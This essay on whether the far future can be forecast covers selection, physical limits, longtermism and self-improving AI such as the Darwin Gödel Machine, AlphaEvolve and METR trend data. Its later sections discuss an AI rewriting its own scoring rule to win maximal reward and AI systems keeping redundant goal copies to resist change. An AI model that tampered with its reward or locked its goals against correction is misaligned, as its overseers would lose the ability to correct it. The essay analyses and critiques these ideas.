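Competition can continue without overall growth. If some people, firms or states reproduce or expand faster than others and pass on whatever makes them do so, their share of the total rises. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a group that grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. The group will be the majority after about 460 years, and make up 99.6% of the population after a thousand. But if 1% of its members leave every year and adopt the majority's way of life, the advantage disappears.

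Selection gives some reason to doubt that low birth rates will last. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. He thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or a dislike of birth control, or cultures that favour large families would spread. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman. A forecast that extends the current decline in fertility and one based on selection could therefore be opposites, and both could be right over different periods.

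Predicting which traits will be favoured once the conditions change is much harder. Bostrom imagines a future in which people can copy human minds onto computers. Copies that hand over arithmetic, language and even personal decisions to specialised programs might outcompete those that do everything themselves. Eventually there could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose all interest in humour, love and games, because endless dull work is more productive.

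He says we have no strong reason to think that future competition would favour these traits, or that it wouldn't. Minds like ours might turn out to be the most efficient kind. Music and humour might survive because they signal qualities that others can't easily observe, as a peacock's tail does. But auditors might find an easier way to verify those qualities. The principle that competitive traits spread is compatible with all of these futures.

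The principle still counts against any future in which unrestricted competition continues for a very long time while the dominant groups keep a practice that seriously disadvantages them. As in Hayek's example of the winged foals, we can rule out some outcomes without knowing what will happen.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the rise of farming was an example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming themselves, or die.

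Competition seems to have had less influence on recent history. Assadi mentions constitutions and religions that have lasted without obviously giving their followers an advantage. One of his explanations is that technology now changes too fast for selection to take effect. A practice that would take 460 years to become dominant won't do so if it stops being useful after 50. If technological progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to work. Forecasts based on selection should therefore be most reliable after the rules of competition stop changing, which is the opposite of what a believer in self-revision expects.

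Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

1. **World government.** A state with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted.
2. **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate powers could agree to avoid such practices and enforce the agreement among themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this on a small scale by limiting licences and taking turns at the best spots.
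3. **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a community can live inefficiently without being conquered. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life partly because farmers could not cross the ocean to reach them.

Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. The definition covers Assadi's first condition and some forms of the second. They disagree mainly about defence. Bostrom expects communities that sacrifice efficiency to lose out to those that don't, whereas Assadi leaves open whether the less efficient communities could be safe enough for their inefficiency not to matter.

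If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

If the three failures have probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, the lower bound is 21%. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but argues that one would have to be very confident about the future to dismiss the possibility. How confident depends on what counts as dismissing it, since giving each failure a 20% chance reduces the lower bound to 0.8%. These numbers are also hard to justify. Assadi points out that in AD 600, someone asking whether one state would soon rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and missed the rise of Islam.

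The conditions would also have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Assadi thinks AI systems might help such a government last, because these systems don't die of old age and people could restore them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. But if a government stopped competition, the future would depend on what its leaders wanted, which we can't predict from the theory of selection.

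### Physical limits

A society that can revise its own laws still cannot exceed the speed of light. Bostrom notes that even if people colonised space in every direction at that speed, their resources would grow only as a power of time. The volume they could reach would be proportional to the cube of the time since they set out. A population growing by a fixed percentage each year would eventually outgrow these resources, so either population growth slows or resources per person fall.

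Energy use shows how soon this could matter. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If this grew by 2% a year, it would pass the following limits:

| Supply | Power in watts | Years until 2% growth exceeds it |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,540 |
| A hundred billion suns | 3.8 × 10<sup>37</sup> | 2,820 |

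The last row is roughly the power output of all the stars in a galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody from Earth could collect its energy within 2,820 years. We can therefore be confident that energy use won't grow by 2% a year for the next three thousand years, whatever people invent and however they govern themselves.

Average growth in energy use is a broad feature of the future, and we can predict its upper limit better over a million years than over a hundred because the limit gets tighter over longer periods. Even if people were using the power of a hundred billion suns in 10,000 years, energy use would have grown by an average of less than 0.6% a year. If reaching that level took a million years, the average would be less than 0.006%. An unexpected source a thousand times more powerful would only raise the first figure from 0.56% to 0.63%.

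Economic output is less certain, because people may find ways to get more value from the same energy. Assadi argues that if a fixed amount of resources can provide only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then push it back to subsistence level, which would make modern prosperity a short interval between two long periods of poverty. But people could limit how many children they have or how many copies of digital minds they make, so physical limits alone don't determine which outcome we should expect.

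The speed of light also limits government. A state with colonies 1,000 light-years away would need at least 2,000 years to send them a question and get an answer, so it could not respond to a rebellion there in any ordinary way. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could instead send out only colonists whose basic goals include obeying its laws and passing this goal on to their descendants. Whether this would work for millions of years is far less certain than the delay.

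Forecasters can still be wrong about the limits. In 1862, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not keep shining for many more millions of years unless it had an unknown source of energy. That source turned out to be nuclear fusion. Kelvin's limit, like the food limit in Lenski's flasks, was based on known resources. Such limits are less reliable than those based on well-tested laws, though usually much tighter.

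They are also nearly all upper limits. Physics rules out a population of 10<sup>50</sup> people in the year 3000, but it doesn't require that there be any people at all. To set a lower limit above zero, we would need to know that people will avoid or survive every disaster, including those whose risks Leslie and Rees tried to estimate.

### Trying to influence the far future

Longtermists hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long-run future. Applying this view requires knowing how our actions change the probabilities of outcomes, which we may know even when we can't predict the outcomes. A driver doesn't know whether she will crash this year, but she has good reason to think that a seat belt lowers her chance of dying. Similarly, somebody who has no idea whether humanity will exist in the year 3000 might still know of a way to make it more likely.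 Being able to predict an event also doesn't mean we can change it, as with eclipses.

Even if an action changes a probability today, later events may undo the change. Tarsney models this problem in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One is a public health programme in poor countries, which provides an extra 10,000 years of healthy life on average. The other is research into preventing pandemics, which might prevent an existential catastrophe and so make a lasting difference.

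Suppose the research prevents humanity from dying out in 2060. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2900, the benefit ends there. The benefit could also end if the world would have reached the same good state without the research, for instance because another intelligent species evolved and built its own civilisation. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a constant yearly rate r, the share of the original effect that we should expect to remain after t years is

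e<sup>−rt</sup>.

With r = 0.001, or about one such event per thousand years, half of the effect is gone after 693 years and 0.0045% remains after 10,000 years.

How much this matters depends on how valuable each future year is. If every year of human survival is equally valuable, the remaining effect summed over all future years is 1/r, equivalent to 1,000 years of the full effect. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people kept settling new stars at a constant speed, the total is proportional to 6/r<sup>4</sup>. Making r ten times smaller then makes the total 10,000 times larger, so a small disagreement about r can matter more than almost everything else in the calculation.

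Nobody knows r, and allowing for this uncertainty gives the far future more weight. Suppose someone is 99% sure that r is 0.001 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is only 0.00001, perhaps because humanity will become very hard to destroy. The expected share after 10,000 years rises from 0.0045% to about 0.9%, a 200-fold increase, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney reaches mixed conclusions partly for this kind of reason. The case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, which many people are reluctant to base decisions on.

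A constant r also leaves out self-revision, because r will change if society keeps changing how it deals with disasters. It could fall towards zero if some feature of civilisation became permanent, or rise if people kept inventing new ways to destroy themselves. An action that is worthwhile if r falls may have almost no lasting effect if r rises.

The model assumes that we at least know whether an action initially helps. The argument from cluelessness, made by the philosopher James Lenman in 2000, challenges this. Almost anything we do affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, and those children affect others in turn. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman's life and thereby makes Hitler's birth possible. If the unforeseeable consequences of an act are vastly larger than the foreseeable ones, we seem to have no idea whether the act is good overall.

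One reply is that these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman could lead to a tyrant, but so could killing her, and the bandit has no reason to think one more likely than the other. He can therefore base his decision on the effects he can foresee. This seems right for cases like this.

Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that the reply fails when there are specific reasons on both sides. For example, saving children's lives in a poor country may change the size of its population, which may affect its economy, politics and the environment. Some of these effects look good and others bad, and they are not symmetric, so we can't ignore them. If we know only that an action changes the chance of human survival by between −0.1 and +0.2 percentage points, the midpoint is positive, but we may have no good reason to act on it.

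Some longtermists respond by concentrating on extinction, because its long-run effect is unusually clear. Deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone means there will be people for longer, whatever they go on to believe or build. However, whether that is good depends on how they live, and in Bostrom's two scenarios a surviving civilisation contains little or nothing that we value.

The public health programme also has unforeseeable effects on the far future, so cluelessness isn't a reason to prefer helping people now either. Someone who ignores these effects for the health programme but counts them against the pandemic research is applying two standards. If she ignores them for both, she can compare the two using whatever evidence she has about their other effects and how long those effects will last.

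## Do AI systems that improve themselves make the future harder to foresee?

How long an action's effects last depends partly on how quickly society changes. AI systems that rewrite their own software might speed up change until nobody could keep track of it. They might also let whoever controls them permanently stop some kinds of change.

### Agents that edit their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite any part of itself once it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can find such proofs for most changes to real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced them with tests. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It works like this:

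1. An archive starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be parents, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
4. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
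5. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. Agents that do well enough go on to larger sets.
6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a low score. The system then returns to step 2.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Part of the difference between the sample and the full set is probably luck, because choosing the best of many agents on a small sample favors those that the sample happened to suit.

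The self-revision seems to have helped, because when the researchers let the original agent do all the rewriting, scores rose early and then levelled off. The path to the best agent was hard to foresee. Two agents in its line of descent scored worse than their parents, so a forecaster watching the scores might have dismissed that line. The improvements were less surprising, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole, or making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best.

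The language model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive all stayed fixed. The agents could improve the tools they used to make changes, but not how the system judged those changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. A fixed computer can run all of these, so they are no harder to predict in principle than other software.

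AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs for a given problem. Gemini language models propose variations on the better programs, and an automatic evaluator scores the new versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, so people still decide what counts as better. But AlphaEvolve has also improved the models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it made one of the calculations in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

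### How strong is the feedback?

Progress may not accelerate even if AI helps to build better AI, because each improvement may help less than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

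They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 0.065-point gain raises research productivity by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point.

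The best evidence they have suggests that productivity grows by about 9% for each point on the index. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By the time the index had risen another 16 points, Anthropic's engineers said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Growth of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. At 9%, AI amplifies progress, but the effect fades: a 10% gain in efficiency leads to further gains of about 5.6%, 3.2%, 1.8% and so on, and the whole series adds up to about 23%.

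The estimate is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a 2025 study found that AI tools slowed engineers down. But Cunningham's team also expects the effect per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In one comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from companies describing their own products, and OpenAI's doesn't measure how much the AI helps.

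Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to just over $50 million, and further improvements to the same process save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that affect the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, and a forecaster who watched only AI research would then expect too much change elsewhere.

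It may be hard to tell in time whether gains from AI self-improvement are compounding or shrinking. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that is above 1 when improvements compound from one generation of AI systems to the next. It concludes that this number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid even when it is below 1. For example, if each round of gains is 0.95 times the last, the gains after three rounds are 86% of their original size, compared with 116% if each round is 1.05 times the last. With noisy data, nobody could confidently tell these apart. After 50 rounds, the gains are 8% of their original size in the first case and more than eleven times as large in the second.

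### When minds exceed ours

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that forecasting would fail altogether once minds greater than ours drive progress, and that "our models must be discarded" at that point. He said science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

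The reasoning resembles Popper's. To predict in detail what a better mind will invent, we would have to invent it ourselves. But we may still be able to forecast some of what such minds will achieve. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict that the grandmaster will win. That prediction is possible because we know the grandmaster is trying to win, and we might not know what a superintelligence is trying to do.

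Vinge also distinguished minds that think better than ours from minds that only think faster. At a million times human speed, thirty years of thought takes about 16 minutes. A forecast that would have held for thirty years of human research could then be out of date within an hour, so stating a forecast's horizon in years may be misleading when the pace of research can change. Other things would speed up much less. Children would still take years to grow up, and a message to a distant star would take as long to arrive as it does now.

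Vinge's own forecast was fairly conventional. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He also argued that if such machines were possible, people would build them, since any country that banned them would only ensure that somebody else got them first. So for the period before superhuman intelligence, he relied on a hardware trend and competition, as people who defend broad forecasts do. He didn't show that physical limits or competition would stop mattering afterward.

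A different argument, from online discussions of AI safety, is that no self-modifying system can guarantee anything about its later decisions. To control its effects on the world, a system has to detect, model and correct them. It can do this for only some effects, but selection acts on all of them. If an effect of a component helps that component last or spread, the component becomes more common, whether or not the system has detected the effect. Even a single AI system consists of many parts that wear out and need replacing, so selection would act on those parts and eventually defeat the system's attempts at control.

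Critics reply that this depends on the system and the world it is in. Limited control may still be enough to make some behavior predictable. For example, a program might be able to rewrite everything except one rule, which makes it choose A over B, and reject any edit it can't prove will leave that rule alone. As long as its hardware works, it will certainly choose A over B. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly judge every possible edit, but this one doesn't need to, because it can reject the doubtful ones. It is less clear whether a system this cautious could cope with a complicated world. A similar concern led Zhang and colleagues to give up on proofs.

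The two sides also disagree about timing. A defender of the argument expects selection to drive humanity extinct within hundreds of years at most, while one sceptic doubts that it would have a measurable effect before the Sun dies. If the defender is right, we can make a fairly specific forecast about the broad outcome, that AI systems will end up doing whatever keeps their components in existence, so the argument gives little support to the claim that the future is unpredictable.

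### What the measurements say

Progress in AI is easier to measure than most social change, so it might be possible to forecast it from trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this "time horizon" had been doubling every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for data since 2024.

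Suppose somebody had relied on the 207-day trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend from there gives the following forecasts:

| Model | Date | Forecast | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | about 4 hours | at least 16 hours |

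The forecaster would have correctly predicted that time horizons would keep growing exponentially, but the forecast would have been too low by a factor of two after nine months and by a factor of at least four after just over a year. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, far too little to close the gap.

The choice of trend matters more the further ahead we look. Over two years, a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the time horizon by about 12, and one of 89 days by almost 300. Anthropic's estimate in June 2026 was roughly four months, which gives a factor of about 64. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so testing forecasts beyond that length will require new and longer tasks.

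The faster doubling doesn't prove that AI was improving itself, since companies were also spending more on computing power and using new training methods. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests steadier progress. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and by about 14 in data up to September 2026. Progress was faster than before 2024, but it didn't speed up further as AI took on more of the research.

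Expert judgement hasn't been a reliable substitute for trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Adjusting expert forecasts upwards wouldn't reliably fix this, because forecasters have also overestimated progress. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century.

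Forecasts of acceleration differ widely too. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts don't strictly conflict, because they concern different events, but they suggest quite different courses for the next decade.

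Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave much of society's future uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Benchmark scores rose enormously over the same period. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The economy's slow response to AI makes some broad features of society's future easier to predict for now, but nobody knows how long it will last.

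### Lock-in

AI might eventually slow social change. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years or longer. The goals of human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors have different ideas. An AI system can make exact copies of its goals, compare the copies and repair any that have changed.

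Keeping several copies of an AI system's goals could preserve them for a very long time. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy would probably not last a century. If the system instead keeps eleven copies, compares them once a year and restores any that differ from the majority, the goals are lost only if at least six copies fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about one in two billion per year, or 0.04% over a million years.

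However, the result depends almost entirely on the copies being corrupted independently. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance per year that a shared design flaw corrupts all the copies at once, the goals will last about 10,000 years on average, and adding more copies won't help. The system would also preserve any mistake its designers made when they first wrote the goals.

The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same. The instruction "give every citizen one vote" seems clear, but if people could copy their minds, somebody would have to decide whether a thousand copies get one vote or a thousand. This is a version of Kauffman's problem, since nobody can prepare a rule for every case that might come up. The institution could keep software copies of its founders' minds and ask them, but the copies might disagree, or their answers might depend on how the question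 is worded.

Competition is another obstacle to lock-in. An institution that never changes its goals may lose to rivals that do, so lock-in can last only while at least one of Assadi's three conditions holds, such as a world government. But an institution could keep its goals and still improve its weapons and factories, so only the goals themselves would put it at a disadvantage.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes other ways values could persist. Rulers might no longer die of old age, and people might be able to choose their successors' preferences or even make their own permanent. A self-revising process can therefore end its own revisions. The parliament that required 67 votes to change its procedure could have required all 100, and a single member who liked the rules could then have kept them in place indefinitely.

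Lock-in would make the period after it easier to predict, but not necessarily the period before. Suppose two ideologies, Red and Blue, are equally likely to be in power in 2100. Without lock-in, power has a 20% chance of passing to the other side each century. Someone who knows in 2100 that Red rules can then give Red only a 50.3% chance of ruling in 3100, because after ten centuries of possible changes it hardly matters who ruled at the start. If whoever rules in 2100 locks in their position perfectly, that chance is 100%.

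Lock-in helps a forecaster today much less. She has to give Red a 50% chance of ruling in 3100 with or without it, because she doesn't know who will be in power when it happens. She does learn that 3100 and 4100 will have the same rulers, so her uncertainty about two thousand years of history shrinks to uncertainty about one event. That event might depend on an election, a war or which company finishes a project first, the kinds of details people find hardest to foresee.

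Lock-in also fixes only some features of the future. If an institution preserved a religion for a million years, we could predict that people would still be practising it, but not what music they would listen to or what machines they would build. We also don't know whether or when lock-in will happen. A forecaster who gives it a 30% chance has to put 30% weight on a very stable future and 70% on a very changeable one.

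### A forecast from self-modification itself

Some people think self-modification leads to a predictable outcome. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) describes a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. The program gets 100 points for solving the puzzle and loses one for every move. From the paper's starting position, the solution takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. If the program can also rewrite its own scoring rule, it can switch to one that always gives an infinite score, and then moving tiles can't improve its score.

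Menezes concludes that any superintelligence designed to maximise a score will eventually tamper with its scoring rule and become inert. Protecting the rule won't help, he says, because a superintelligence can by definition get around any protection that people devise. But among systems that arise through evolution, those that stop acting die out, so the survivors are those that act to keep themselves in existence. He thinks nobody could control them.

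The argument compares scores under two different rules. Under the original rule, a program that spends its first step rewriting the rule and leaves the puzzle unsolved scores −1, which is much worse than 98. A program that judges each action by its present rule would refuse to make the change, while one that tries to make the number in its memory as large as possible would make it. The outcome depends on the program's design, not its intelligence. Menezes also infers too much from the word "superintelligence". No mind, however intelligent, can force a win at noughts and crosses against a child who knows the right replies, and some protections might be just as impossible to defeat.

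He allows for two exceptions. Conscious beings might not behave as score-maximisers. A designed system might also start an evolutionary process before it learns to change its own goals. The better people protect those goals, the more time the system has to start that process, so he thinks strong safeguards could make the dangerous outcome more likely.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume similar abilities but forecast nearly the opposite, since they expect that a system able to inspect and repair its own code could use that ability to keep its goals. Both outcomes could occur in different systems, but the long-run future would depend mostly on the systems that kept working. If 99 out of 100 systems became inert, people would switch them off and build more like the hundredth.
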